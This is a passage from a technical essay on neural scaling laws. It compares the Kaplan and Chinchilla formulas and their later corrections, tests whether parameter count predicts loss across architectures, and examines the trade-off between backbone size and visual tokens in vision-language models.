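At the best split of compute between parameters and data, the extra loss from limited parameters times its exponent α equals the extra loss from limited data times its exponent β. Solving for the parameter count N shows that it grows with compute C as C^(β/(α+β)), which is close to C^0.5 because α and β are similar. For a model with GPT-3's size and data, the parameter term is about 0.02 and the data term about 0.07, so it had many more parameters than it could use well with so little training text.

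The team tested both rules at a budget of 10²¹ operations, for which the 2020 rule recommends about 4.7 billion parameters and the team's own rule about 2.8 billion. They trained a model of each size with the same ratio of depth to width, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss.

Hoffmann and colleagues then repeated the comparison at full scale. They trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher took. Chinchilla has the same number of layers as Gopher but half the width. It had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of test text, and did better on most benchmarks. The comparison is imperfect because they trained Chinchilla with a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different tokenizer, and they warn that some of the test text may have been in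 its much larger training set. But those differences are small compared with the fourfold difference in size.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the way Kaplan and colleagues had handled the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it over the course of a run, which improves the loss. The 2020 runs lowered it on a schedule about 130 billion tokens long, whatever the size of the model. Measuring the loss partway through such a run makes short training look worse than it would if the schedule matched the length of training. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than the amount of training data.

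Later work points mainly to other causes. Pearce and Song (2024, *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*) argue that the main one was that Kaplan et al. left embeddings out of N while studying small models. Embeddings make up a smaller share of larger models, so the non-embedding part grows faster than the whole. If the best total size grows roughly as the square root of compute, the best non-embedding size will seem to grow faster.

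To test this, they used the 2022 formula to generate artificial results for models of the sizes used in 2020, counting only non-embedding parameters. The exponent came out at 0.74 to 0.78, close to the original 0.73. They also trained five tiny models with up to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings. Changing the learning-rate schedule made much less difference.

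Leaving embeddings out of the parameter count made the curves for models of different depths merge into one, but it also led to bad advice about how large to make a model.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reran the 2020 experiment and fixed one problem at a time. They began with an exponent close to 0.88, which is what the 2020 team had found before adjusting for batch size (the number of tokens per training step). The exponent then fell as follows:

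- It fell to 0.70 when they counted the arithmetic in the model's last layer, which produces the token probabilities.
- It fell to 0.60 when they corrected the warmup, an opening phase in which the learning rate rises gradually. The original warmup was too long for small models and made them look inefficient.
- It fell to 0.52 when they tuned the optimizer's settings.

They reached 0.52 without lowering the learning rate during training at all, so the schedule can't be the main explanation.

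This also makes the near-universal 0.7 that Henighan and colleagues found less certain. It matches the 2020 figure for language, which turned out to be too high, and the two projects shared researchers and methods. But the cause might be different, since Henighan and colleagues' models of raw pixels had a vocabulary of only 256 colour values, and embeddings would have made up a much smaller share of those models.

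### Errors in the 2022 formula

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published had problems of their own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a chart, using the position and colour of each dot, and fitted the formula again. They got

L(N, D) = 1.817 + 482.0/N^0.348 + 2085.4/D^0.366

This formula fits the recovered data much better. The published constants had been rounded too much, and the fitting program had stopped before it found the best values, as the original team confirmed. The published constants imply that a developer with Chinchilla's compute budget should use about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the team's other two methods, while the new constants imply about 20.

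The new constants are still uncertain. The constant 2085.4 has a standard error of about 1,293. For budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues could narrow the best ratio only to between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter.

The way researchers count parameters also affects the fitted exponent. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recalculated the sizes of 50 of the 2022 models from their listed dimensions. With a standard formula, every result differed from the published count, by up to 15%. The best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter whichever counts they used. But when they added or subtracted the same number of parameters for every model, the exponent α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, though that number was never more than about 40 million. Including or excluding embeddings has a similar effect, so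 it isn't safe to combine an exponent from one study with a parameter count from another.

### A small model against a large one

Suppose one model has 8 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, and another has 175 billion and trains on 300 billion tokens, like GPT-3. They have the same architecture. The constants published by Hoffmann and colleagues give these losses:

| | 8B on 15 trillion tokens | 175B on 300 billion tokens |
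|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| From limited size, A/N^α | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| From limited data, B/D^β | 0.084 | 0.251 |
| Predicted loss | 1.95 | 2.00 |

The smaller model has a lower predicted loss, although the larger one has 22 times as many parameters. The smaller model's size term is 0.114 higher, but its data term is 0.167 lower. Training it takes about 2.3 times as much compute. If it were trained on only about 6.6 trillion tokens, to match the larger model's compute, its predicted loss would be 1.97, which is still lower than the larger model's.

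One way to check this is to put the same two models into the other formulas, along with Chinchilla and Gopher, for which the real result is known.

| Formula | Chinchilla | Gopher | 8B on 15 trillion | 175B on 300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, with N and D | 1.69 | 1.63 | 1.98 | 1.66 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.94 | 1.99 | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.97 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.01 |

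Losses are comparable along a row but not between the 2020 formula and the other two, because the training texts and tokenizers were different.

The 2020 formula wrongly ranks Gopher above Chinchilla because it assumes that training continues until the loss stops improving, which overrates a very large model trained on little text. Both later formulas rank the two correctly, but they disagree about the 8-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter models. With the corrected constants, the larger model's predicted loss is lower by about 0.01, which is practically a tie.

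The example is also a long extrapolation. The largest model in the 2022 fit had 16 billion parameters, and the longest training runs used about 500 billion tokens. The model in the example is 11 times as large, and its dataset is 30 times as large.

There is a further reason for caution, which has to do with the form of the equation. Adding separate terms for size and data implies that extra parameters reduce the loss by the same amount however much data the model has seen. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two large sets of training runs and found that it was false. Increasing size and data together helped more than the separate terms predict. They corrected the formula by raising the sum of the two terms to a power k:

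L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

The new formula is the same as the 2022 formula when k = 1. Their fits gave k between 0.31 and 0.45, and the new formula usually predicted held-out runs much more accurately.

The old formula was off by up to several percent where size and data were most out of balance. The two models in the example have about 1,900 and 1.7 tokens per parameter, so both are badly out of balance, and the predicted gap between them is under 3%. On the original 2022 measurements, however, Videau and colleagues found a weaker interaction, with k at about 0.77, and the new formula was only about as accurate as the old one.

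So the calculation can't show which of these two models has the lower loss. It does suggest that, even with the corrected constants, a model with about 10 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would match the loss of the 175-billion-parameter one. Fifty times as much data can roughly make up for a model being 17 times smaller, with no change of architecture. Chinchilla and Gopher are better evidence that a smaller model can have a lower loss than a larger one, because researchers trained both and measured their losses.

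### What N alone can predict

In all of these formulas, loss falls as N rises if D stays the same. Premise 2 is therefore well supported for models that share an architecture and training method and are trained on the same amount of similar text. The exponent is much less certain, since it varies with the kind of data and with which parameters researchers count.

Whether N can rank models trained on different amounts of data depends on how their developers chose those amounts. When almost everyone used about 300 billion tokens, D hardly varied, so ranking models by size was reasonable. Ranking by size would also work if every developer used 20 tokens per parameter, because larger models would then have more data too, although part of their advantage would come from that data. Training compute would be about 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so doubling N would quadruple the compute.

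Neither pattern describes current practice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. That goal ignores the cost of running the model after training, which is lower for smaller models. Developers therefore train some small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so N no longer indicates how much data a model has seen.

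N can still be used to estimate the lowest loss a model could reach with a given architecture and kind of text. By the published 2022 formula, no amount of data would bring the 8-billion-parameter model's loss below about 1.86, while the 175-billion one would reach about 1.84 if it also trained on 15 trillion tokens. How close a model has come to its limit depends on its training.

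## Whether the same scaling law holds for a different architecture

Nearly all the models behind the laws in the last section were Transformers of one basic design. Premise 3 is that the same law holds for other architectures. This is mostly true in a weak sense, because their loss also tends to fall along a smooth curve. But ranking two models by size only works if their architectures share the same curve, with the same numbers in the formula, and in experiments they usually don't.

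### How two curves can differ

Suppose the part of the loss that more parameters can reduce is A/N^α, where N is the parameter count. Two architectures can differ in the exponent α, the constant A, or the best split of training compute between parameters and data.

If the scaling laws of two architectures differ only in the constant, the architecture with the lower constant is better at every size. Because exponents are small, a modest difference in the constant has the same effect as a large difference in parameter count. With an exponent of 0.3, an architecture whose constant is 10% lower matches models of the other architecture that are 42% larger.

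If the exponents differ, the curves cross. Here is an invented example, with N in millions of parameters:

| Parameters | Architecture P: N^−0.1 | Architecture Q: 2 × N^−0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| 100 million | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 1 billion | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 billion | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 100 billion | 0.32 | 0.20 |

A team that compared the two at 100 million parameters would choose P, even though Q does better above about a billion. Ranking models by size can also fail both below and above that point. A Q model with 300 million parameters (0.64) does slightly worse than a P model with 100 million (0.63), and a Q model with 5 billion (0.36) does better than a P model with 10 billion (0.40).

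The best split of compute between model size and data matters even when two architectures reach the same loss with the same compute. If one does so with a large model and the other with a smaller model and more data, the two models are equally good but have different parameter counts.

### Ten architectures in 2022

Researchers used to compare a new architecture with the Transformer at only one or two sizes. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained over 100 text-only models of ten architectures, with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. Every model trained for the same number of steps on the same web text. The team then fine-tuned the models on standard language tests, including GLUE, a set of sentence-understanding tasks. These are some of the results:

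| Model | Total parameters | Loss | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, small | 60 million | 2.02 | 78.1 |
| Transformer, large | 738 million | 1.61 | 86.4 |
| Performer, large | 739 million | 2.16 | 62.4 |
| Switch Transformer, base | 2.0 billion | 1.66 | 84.2 |
| MLP-Mixer, XL | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 57.3 |

(The paper gives these losses with a minus sign, as negative log-perplexity.)

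The Performer uses an approximation of attention that requires less computation on long inputs. With 739 million parameters, it had a higher loss and a lower GLUE score than a Transformer with 60 million. Going from the base size to the large one improved the Performer's loss by only 2.7%, compared with 8.4% for the Transformer.

The Switch Transformer, an MoE model with 2.0 billion parameters in total, had a slightly higher loss than the dense Transformer with 738 million. But it used only about a third as much computation per pass, and it did better than a dense model with nearly the same computation. The total count overstates an MoE model's size, which mostly explains this result.

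The MLP-Mixer result also counts against premise 4. This model replaces attention in part of the network with a simpler way of mixing tokens. It had the same loss as the large Transformer but scored 29 points lower on GLUE. Models with different architectures may therefore have quite different abilities even when their loss is equal.

Which architecture scales best depends on whether scale is measured by compute or parameter count. Tay and colleagues fitted a straight line to each architecture's results on both measures. The ordinary Transformer's loss improved faster with compute than that of the Universal Transformer, which reuses the same parameters several times (slopes of 0.54 and 0.50). The Universal Transformer's loss improved faster with parameter count (0.56, compared with 0.47 for the ordinary Transformer).

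These are old results, and the set-up closely followed a recipe for ordinary Transformers, which may have put the other architectures at a disadvantage. The team also warned that it had scaled up its largest Switch model badly. The Performer's deficit is probably too large to come from small differences in tuning, but I wouldn't read much into gaps of a few hundredths.

### A controlled comparison at one size

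Recurrent layers have improved since the LSTMs that Kaplan and colleagues tested, and some current models combine them with attention. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) took the design of Olmo 3 7B, an open language model, and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with recurrent ones. They kept the training as close to the original as they could.

The hybrid reached Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, after 49% fewer training tokens, and the same loss on web text after 35% fewer. The hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters and Olmo 3 has 6.8 billion, so size explains very little of the difference. However, the hybrid did worse than Olmo 3 on code at the end of pre-training and only caught up after a further phase of training.

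Researchers need to train each architecture at many scales to tell whether the exponent or the constant differs, because one pair of models can't show which. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) reports such an analysis. Hybrids showed intermediate scaling behaviour, and those that mix both mechanisms within a layer needed slightly more data. Adding experts lowered every architecture's loss by about 0.08.

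### Crossing curves in image models

*Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025) compared two designs trained on images and captions, CLIP and MaMMUT, and found that their scaling curves cross. CLIP learns to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, and developers often use its image half as the vision encoder in a vision-language model. MaMMUT learns the same task and also learns to write the caption.

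The team trained both designs at many sizes, on up to 3 billion image-caption pairs. It then measured how often each model misclassified photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, without any training on that specific task. The fitted formulas give these error rates:

| Training compute (operations) | CLIP | MaMMUT |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 42% | 45% |
| 10²⁰ | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| 2.1 × 10²¹ | 20% | 18% |

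CLIP performs better with little compute and MaMMUT with a lot. MaMMUT overtook CLIP between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations on three training datasets, for both image retrieval and classification. For image segmentation after fine-tuning, it did so at about 10¹⁸ operations.

The two exponents are nearly the same, at 0.227 for CLIP and 0.233 for MaMMUT. The curves cross mainly because MaMMUT has a larger coefficient but a lower error floor (7.6% at unlimited compute, compared with 11.1% for CLIP). Nezhurina and colleagues warn that the exponents alone don't show which design scales better.

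The best split between model size and training samples also differed. In a separate set of fits, based on the number of training samples, the best use of 2.1 × 10²¹ operations for CLIP is a model with about 279 million parameters trained on 23 billion samples. For MaMMUT, it is a model with about 522 million parameters trained on 12 billion samples. The MaMMUT model would be nearly twice as large, but its predicted accuracy is practically the same, at 79.8% compared with 79.4% for CLIP.

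MaMMUT differs from CLIP in both architecture and training task, and neither model answers questions about pictures. The main evidence on models that do comes from Shukor and colleagues.

### Early and late fusion at equal compute

Shukor and colleagues trained their 457 models from scratch on images and text together, without a pretrained language model or vision encoder. One group used early fusion, and another used late fusion, with a separate vision encoder. A third group used early fusion with sparse MoE layers, in which each token used one of eight experts.

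The models had between 0.3 and 4 billion active parameters, and the team varied their width but kept the number of layers fixed. The standard training mixture was 45% image captions, 45% documents that mix images and text, and 10% plain text. For each group, the team fitted the Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to the average loss on these three kinds of data. For sparse models, N is the number of active parameters.

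| | Early fusion | Late fusion | Sparse early fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.904 | 1.891 | 2.158 |
| Exponent for size, α | 0.301 | 0.290 | 0.710 |
| Exponent for data, β | 0.335 | 0.338 | 0.372 |
| Exponent of loss against compute | −0.049 | −0.049 | −0.047 |
| Exponent of best size against compute | 0.526 | 0.636 | 0.361 |
| Exponent of best token count against compute | 0.473 | 0.462 | 0.656 |

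The exponent relating loss to compute is almost the same for early and late fusion. With 100 times the compute, the best model's loss falls by about 20% in either case. Early fusion did slightly better at small sizes, but the gap shrank as the models grew.

The best sizes are less alike. When compute grows 100-fold, the table implies that the best model size grows as follows:

- Early fusion: 100^0.526, or about 11-fold.
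- Late fusion: 100^0.636, or about 19-fold.
- Sparse early fusion: 100^0.361, or about 5-fold in active parameters.

The optimal number of training tokens grows about 9-fold, 8-fold and 21-fold respectively. Two developers who each allocate their compute optimally could therefore train models of very different sizes that reach similar loss.

However, the 19-fold figure for late fusion is probably too high. A model 19 times as large that trains on 8 times as many tokens would need roughly 157 times the compute, unless the vision encoder's share of it shrank a great deal. Other numbers in the paper suggest a lower exponent. The rule from the previous section, β/(α+β), gives 0.538 for late fusion, although it is only approximate for models with a separate encoder. The paper's text also says that the best ratio of parameters to tokens grows as C^0.076, which again implies an exponent of about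 0.54. With that exponent, the best model size grows about 12-fold, hardly more than for early fusion.

Late-fusion models have more parameters for a given compute budget. Only about 54% of the tokens in the standard mixture come from images, so training a parameter in the vision encoder takes about half as much compute as training one in the main network. In several of the comparisons at equal compute, the early-fusion model had 1.63 billion parameters and the late-fusion model had 1.75 billion. When both kinds had the same total number of parameters, early fusion had the lower loss.

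### Why the sparse models need more data

Sparse models had a clearly lower loss than dense models with the same number of active parameters, though the gap narrowed as the models grew.

The sparse models' size exponent, 0.710, is more than twice that of the dense early-fusion models. Doubling the active parameters cuts the size term by 39% in the sparse fit and by 19% in the dense one. Because the size term shrinks so quickly in the sparse fit, more data soon becomes the better use of extra compute. The exponent reflects total as well as active parameters, since each sparse model had eight experts and doubling the active count roughly doubled the total. It therefore doesn't show that an active parameter is inherently more valuable in a sparse model.

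Shukor and colleagues also fitted the lowest loss at each compute budget C as a constant times a power of C. The constant is 26.3 for sparse models and 29.6 for dense ones, and they take this as a sign that sparse models reach lower loss. But the constants are hard to compare on their own because the exponents differ slightly. At 10²¹ operations, a difference of 0.002 in the exponent changes the predicted loss by about 10%, nearly enough to cancel the 11% difference between the constants. The direct comparisons between trained models are better evidence that sparsity helped.

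### How far the fusion results extend

The fits are uncertain even within the range the team tested. The team repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of its results, and the exponent for the best model size averaged 0.54, with a standard deviation of 0.09. Within one standard deviation of that average, a 100-fold increase in compute would increase the best model size by anywhere from 8-fold to 18-fold. The size exponent was harder to estimate than the data exponent because the team had tested fewer model sizes than token counts.

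The choice of data also affected the exponents. For early-fusion models alone, the exponent of loss against compute was −0.061 on image captions and −0.042 on plain text. Changing the training mixture moved α between 0.25 and 0.33, a wider range than the difference between early and late fusion. Two papers on different architectures may therefore report different exponents because they used different data.

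The formula predicted the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model, about twice the size of the largest model used to fit it, with an average error of 0.6%. Nobody knows whether it would hold for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

The finding that early and late fusion are equal applies to models trained from scratch. This is a more serious limitation, because many developers start from pre-trained parts, as the Qwen team did with Qwen3-VL. When Shukor and colleagues gave both kinds of model pre-trained parts, early fusion could catch up on text and mixed documents with longer training, but catching up on image captions was harder because late fusion's vision encoder had already learned from a large number of images.

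Most of the results are also about loss. The team fine-tuned one model of each kind, each with about 1.5 billion parameters, and tested them on five sets of questions about images. Late fusion averaged 46.8%, early fusion 47.6% and sparse early fusion 48.2%, consistent with their losses. But in another of the team's experiments, two late-fusion models that differed only in the vision encoder's learning rate had the same average loss, 2.655, yet scored 34.8% and 38.5% after fine-tuning. That gap is larger than any difference between the architectures.

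### When kinds of data compete

A multimodal model uses one set of parameters for several kinds of data, so learning one kind may help or hinder learning another. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, running over 250 experiments with text, code, speech, images, molecules, and images or speech paired with text. They converted all the data into tokens so that one network could read and produce every kind.

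Researchers in the 2023 study first trained models on one kind of data at a time. The exponent for size was 0.37 for code, 0.18 for text and 0.12 for images with captions. Doubling a model's size therefore cuts the size term by 23% for code but by 8% for captioned images. Shukor and colleagues found an exponent of 0.31 for image captions, more than twice as high. The two studies measured different things, since models in the 2023 study also had to predict the 1,024 tokens that made up each image, while those in the later study predicted only text. A developer who used the exponent from the wrong study would misjudge the value of a larger model.

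Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained models on pairs of data types, half of the tokens from each, and fitted a formula of this form:

L(both) = average of the two separate losses − S + a/N^p + b/D^q

Here S is the most that the two kinds of data can help each other, and the last two terms measure how much they compete. D is the total number of tokens, and a, b, p and q are constants for that pair of data types. When the model is small or has seen little data, the competition terms are larger than S, and training on both kinds gives a worse loss than training two separate models. As N and D grow, the competition terms shrink, and eventually the two kinds of data help each other.

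For speech and text, the formula predicted that reaching that point would take the least compute with about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. The team tested this by training a 30-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, and it did cross that point, even though they had fit the formula on models with at most 6.7 billion parameters.

Size helps a multimodal model here in a way that a text-only law would miss. A small model may get worse at text when its developer adds speech, while a large one gets better. But the team tested the crossover for only one pair of data types, and the constants differ between pairs, so the 28-billion figure can't be assumed to hold for images and text.

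Shukor and colleagues also saw some competition between mixed documents and image captions. Their models did worse on each when the training data contained more of the other.

### What is universal about the "universal scaling law"

The title of a 2026 paper from Meta might suggest that one law covers every architecture after all. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, give a formula for a model's loss at any point in its training:

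L(x, C) = (1 − Φ(x)) × L₀ + Φ(x) × (L* + αC^β)

C is the total training compute, and x is the share of training completed, after a short initial period. L* is the floor, α and β are fitted constants (β is negative), and L₀ is a fitted offset. The curve Φ describes how the loss falls during training. At the end of training, Φ equals 1, and the formula becomes an ordinary scaling law, L* + αC^β.

This equation has the same form for every family of models, and all the models in one family share the same Φ. A family is a set of models of different sizes trained with the same number of tokens per parameter, the same optimizer, and the same shape of learning-rate schedule. Bu and colleagues found such shared curves for dense models, MoE models, and multimodal models with up to 8 billion active parameters that both read text and generate images.

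The constants differ between model families, so the team fits them separately for each one. β is −0.091 for a family of MoE language models that the team trained itself, and −0.177 for the family of Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, an MoE model with 2.8 trillion total parameters. A 100-fold increase in compute would cut the loss above the floor by 34% in the first family and 56% in the second. The families also differ in their training data and in the text used to measure the loss, so architecture isn't necessarily the cause of the difference in β.

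Within a family, the formula works very well. The team forecast MAI-Base-2's loss during training from much smaller models of the same family and the first 3 of its 95 recorded checkpoints. The forecast was never off by more than 0.7%, even though the run took about 130 times as much compute as the data behind the forecast. (Microsoft had supplied the fitted law for the final loss.)

Premise 3 is therefore reasonable for the form of the law but not for its constants. A developer can train a few small models of a new design, fit the constants and forecast the loss of a large one. A buyer who knows only the sizes of two models with different designs doesn't have the constants for either, so can't tell which has the lower loss.

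### How reliable these comparisons are

Even with many training runs, the constants can depend on how researchers choose the runs and fit the curve. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) tests this for CLIP and text-only language models. It records results from more than 1,000 training runs for each kind of model and uses them to build a statistical model that estimates the results of new runs. It can then test different methods without training more models, each time fitting a curve to small runs and predicting the result at 20 times the compute.

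No combination of methods was best for both language models and CLIP. The Chinchilla formula usually predicted loss better than a simple power law. It also predicted the best model size reasonably well for language models, but not for CLIP. The analysis used the usual estimate of compute, C ≈ 6ND, which fails for CLIP's separate image and text networks, as it does for late fusion.

Quite different sets of constants in the formula can fit the same losses almost equally well, and the best model size depends on those constants. The formula can therefore predict loss accurately and still give the wrong model size. This is a reason to trust the finding that early and late fusion reach similar losses more than the exact growth rates of their best sizes.

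*ScAn-Bench* also warns against generalizing from a single training set-up, since results may differ even between architectures that handle the same kind of data. Its models are small, with at most 357 million parameters for CLIP and 1 billion for language.

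## Language backbone, vision encoder and visual tokens

Two models with the same design can divide their parameters differently between the language backbone and the vision encoder, and a billion extra parameters may help more in one than in the other. The visual information available to a model also depends on the number of visual tokens, which the parameter count does not reflect.

### More visual tokens with no extra parameters

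In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) varied only the limit on visual tokens in InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B. One of their tests was V* Bench, which has 191 questions about tiny details in crowded, high-resolution photographs. Between the lowest limit and the highest, accuracy rose from 53% to 84% for InternVL3.5-8B and by 42 points for Qwen3-VL-8B.

The extra tokens helped because the photographs contained more detail to encode. The team also blurred each photograph by shrinking its longer side to 224 pixels and enlarging it again. InternVL3.5-8B received as many visual tokens as before, but its accuracy rose only from 46% to 53%.

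(On three other benchmarks the gains ranged from 7 to 30 points. The team used only 100 questions from each, and just two of those six gains were clearly larger than chance.)

The backbone has to process every visual token, so extra tokens require more compute. A developer with a fixed amount of compute per question must choose between a larger backbone and more visual tokens.

### When a single visual token is best

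Li, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Inference Optimal VLMs Need Fewer Visual Tokens and More Parameters*, studied this choice by training models with backbones of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. All of them used the same vision encoder, which produces 576 tokens per image, and a small trained network compressed these to as few as one. The team averaged each model's error over nine visual reasoning benchmarks and fitted this formula:

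error = (A/N^α) × (B/T^β) + D

N is the size of the backbone, T is the number of visual tokens, and D is the error that remains however large N and T become. The fitted exponents are α = 0.077 for N and β = 0.015 for T. Doubling the backbone cuts the reducible part of the error by about 5%, while halving the number of tokens raises it by only 1%.

The compute for an answer is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a developer can double the backbone and halve the tokens without using more compute. This lowers the reducible error by about 4%, and each repetition lowers it further until only one visual token is left. For a fixed compute budget, the best choice was therefore the largest backbone that could run within it on a single visual token.

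That result assumes that the text of the question costs nothing. This is realistic for a driver-assistance system that asks the same question about every video frame, because it can process the text once and store the result. Otherwise the backbone must also process Q text tokens, and the cost becomes N(Q + T). Minimising the error at a fixed cost then gives

T = βQ/(α − β)

For a 50-token question, this is about 12 visual tokens. The paper's figure is about 16, one of the few token counts it tested. A longer question justifies more visual tokens because each one adds proportionally less to the total compute.

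The advice fails for reading text in images. On DocVQA and TextVQA, which ask about documents and about writing in photographs, α was 0.029 and β was 0.048, so doubling the backbone and halving the tokens raises the reducible error by about 1.3%. By this result, a task such as reading the total from a receipt is best done with a smaller backbone and as many visual tokens as possible.

The one-token recommendation also depends on how the tokens are compressed. With a different compression method, the team fitted a β of 0.041 and the same α. For a 50-token question, the formula above then gives about 57 visual tokens instead of 12. A larger backbone was still the better use of compute, but this method worked so badly at extreme compression that the team excluded token counts below 36 from the fit.

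### Twenty-six models on high-resolution images

Li, Goyal and colleagues used one low image resolution throughout, whereas Zhao, Dang and colleagues tested 26 released models from the InternVL and QwenVL families at varying resolutions. The sizes given in the models' names ranged from 1B to 72B. They resized the images from four high-resolution benchmarks so that the longer side was between 224 and 2,048 pixels, and added a 4,096-pixel setting for one benchmark, HR-Bench. This gave 650 combinations of model, benchmark and image size.

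They fitted the error rate with a formula modelled on the one from Hoffmann and colleagues:

error = e + A/N^α + B/R^β

Here N counts only the backbone's parameters, R is the average number of visual tokens that reach the backbone, and e is the floor. The team fitted the constants separately for each of 20 pairings of a model series with a benchmark. Overall, the formula accounted for about 90% of the variation in error (coefficient of determination 0.898). The fit was much worse for InternVL on V* Bench, where the coefficient was 0.51 to 0.59.

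This formula adds the effects of backbone size and visual tokens, while the 2025 formula multiplies them. On the new data, the multiplied version's squared error was 53% higher when all 20 pairings shared the same exponents, and 15% higher when each pairing had its own.

The same exponents can imply opposite ways to split a budget, depending on the formula. If the effects multiply, the whole budget should go to the quantity with the larger exponent. If they add, the term with the larger exponent soon becomes very small, so most of any extra budget should go to the other quantity.

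To work out the best split, the team approximated the backbone's compute as proportional to N × R^0.77. (The exponent on R is below 1 because the question's text also takes compute, however many visual tokens there are.) At the best split, N grows with the budget C as C^(β/(β + 0.77α)) and R grows as C^(α/(β + 0.77α)). For two of the series on HR-Bench, ten times the budget gives these results:

| Series | α | β | Growth in best backbone size | Growth in best token count |
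|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 0.756 | 0.162 | 1.7-fold | 10-fold |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.145 | 4.93 | 9.5-fold | 1.07-fold |

A Qwen3-VL user should therefore spend almost all of the extra budget on visual tokens, and an InternVL3.5 user should spend it on a larger backbone. Including the compute used by the encoder and projector did not change the direction of this advice for any of the 20 pairings.

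The team also compared simple rules for choosing a model and image size within a budget, testing each rule on 2,379 choices among settings left out of the fit. Choosing the largest backbone within the budget and the fewest visual tokens gave an error rate 7.2 points above the best available option, on average. Choosing the most visual tokens and the smallest backbone was 4.1 points worse than the best option, and the fitted formula was only 0.8 points worse. The first rule is close to the 2025 advice for visual reasoning, which evidently doesn't apply to large images full of small details.

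### Tiling and continuous resizing

The advice differs between the families largely because they prepare images differently. InternVL uses the grid of up to 12 tiles that best matches the image's proportions, stretches the image to fill it, and turns each 448-by-448-pixel tile into 256 visual tokens. If there is more than one tile, it adds a small copy of the whole image, for a maximum of 3,328 tokens.

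The number of pixels in the original image hardly affects the number of tiles. When the team raised the longer side from 224 to 2,048 pixels, the number of tiles stayed the same for 70% of questions, so the backbone received about as many tokens as before, even though the images were much sharper.

QwenVL resizes the whole image continuously, so its token count increases with the pixel count. Over the same range of image sizes, the token count rose between 34-fold and 88-fold.

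This makes the token exponent for InternVL almost meaningless. InternVL's error fell as the images became sharper, but R, the only visual quantity in the formula, barely changed, so explaining the large improvement required an enormous exponent. On V* Bench, the average token count varied by only about 7%, but with an exponent of 10, that change nearly halves the token term.

Nine of the twelve InternVL estimates of β stopped at exactly 10, the highest value the fitting program allowed. When the team lowered the limit to 3, all twelve stopped at 3. The QwenVL estimates stayed below 0.5 under both limits.

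The team then replaced R with a measure of how much image detail survives resizing and tiling. For InternVL on V* Bench, R² rose from 0.51–0.59 to 0.94–0.96, and none of the new exponents reached a limit. Image detail was therefore a much better explanation than the number of tokens.

According to the paper's appendix, the results therefore don't establish a built-in difference between the two architectures. The advice to InternVL users applies when they can change the image size but not the 12-tile limit. When the team changed the tile limit in the InternVL3.5-8B experiment described above, accuracy on V* Bench rose by 30 points.

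### Whether the families agree on backbone size

Zhao, Dang and colleagues also conclude that the two families "agree on capacity", meaning that they gain similarly from a larger backbone. But the median α is 0.19 for InternVL and 0.59 for QwenVL, so doubling the backbone removes about 12% of the size-dependent error for InternVL and 34% for QwenVL. The QwenVL median excludes three of eight estimates, which stopped at the upper limit. Including them raises the median to 0.78 and the error reduction to 42%.

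These exponents are close only in comparison with those for visual tokens, whose medians are 4.66 and 0.17. They are also very uncertain. When the team repeated the fits on random resamples of the images, the 95% interval for α ran from 0.25 to 10 for Qwen2.5-VL on HR-Bench. With such uncertainty, and only four backbone sizes per QwenVL series to fit a curve to, the data can't show whether the families agree.

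A larger exponent doesn't necessarily mean a larger gain in accuracy, because it applies only to the term A/N^α. On HR-Bench, with a backbone of 6.6 billion parameters, that term is 31 points of error for InternVL3.5 and less than 4 for Qwen3-VL. Doubling the backbone cuts InternVL3.5's error by about 3.0 points and Qwen3-VL's by about 1.5, although Qwen3-VL's exponent is five times as large.

Some of the apparent benefit of a larger backbone may also come from the encoder. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) notes that InternVL3.5 models up to 14B use an encoder with 300 million parameters, while the 38B model uses one about twenty times as large. The Qwen2.5-VL series is a cleaner test of backbone size because its encoder has the same configuration in every model. On *BMMR* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning in many academic disciplines, the series scored 13.6 at 3B, 26.1 at 7B, 34.1 at 32B and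 38.2 at 72B. A larger backbone can therefore help a great deal without a larger encoder, although the models may also differ in training.

### Questions that stayed wrong at almost every size

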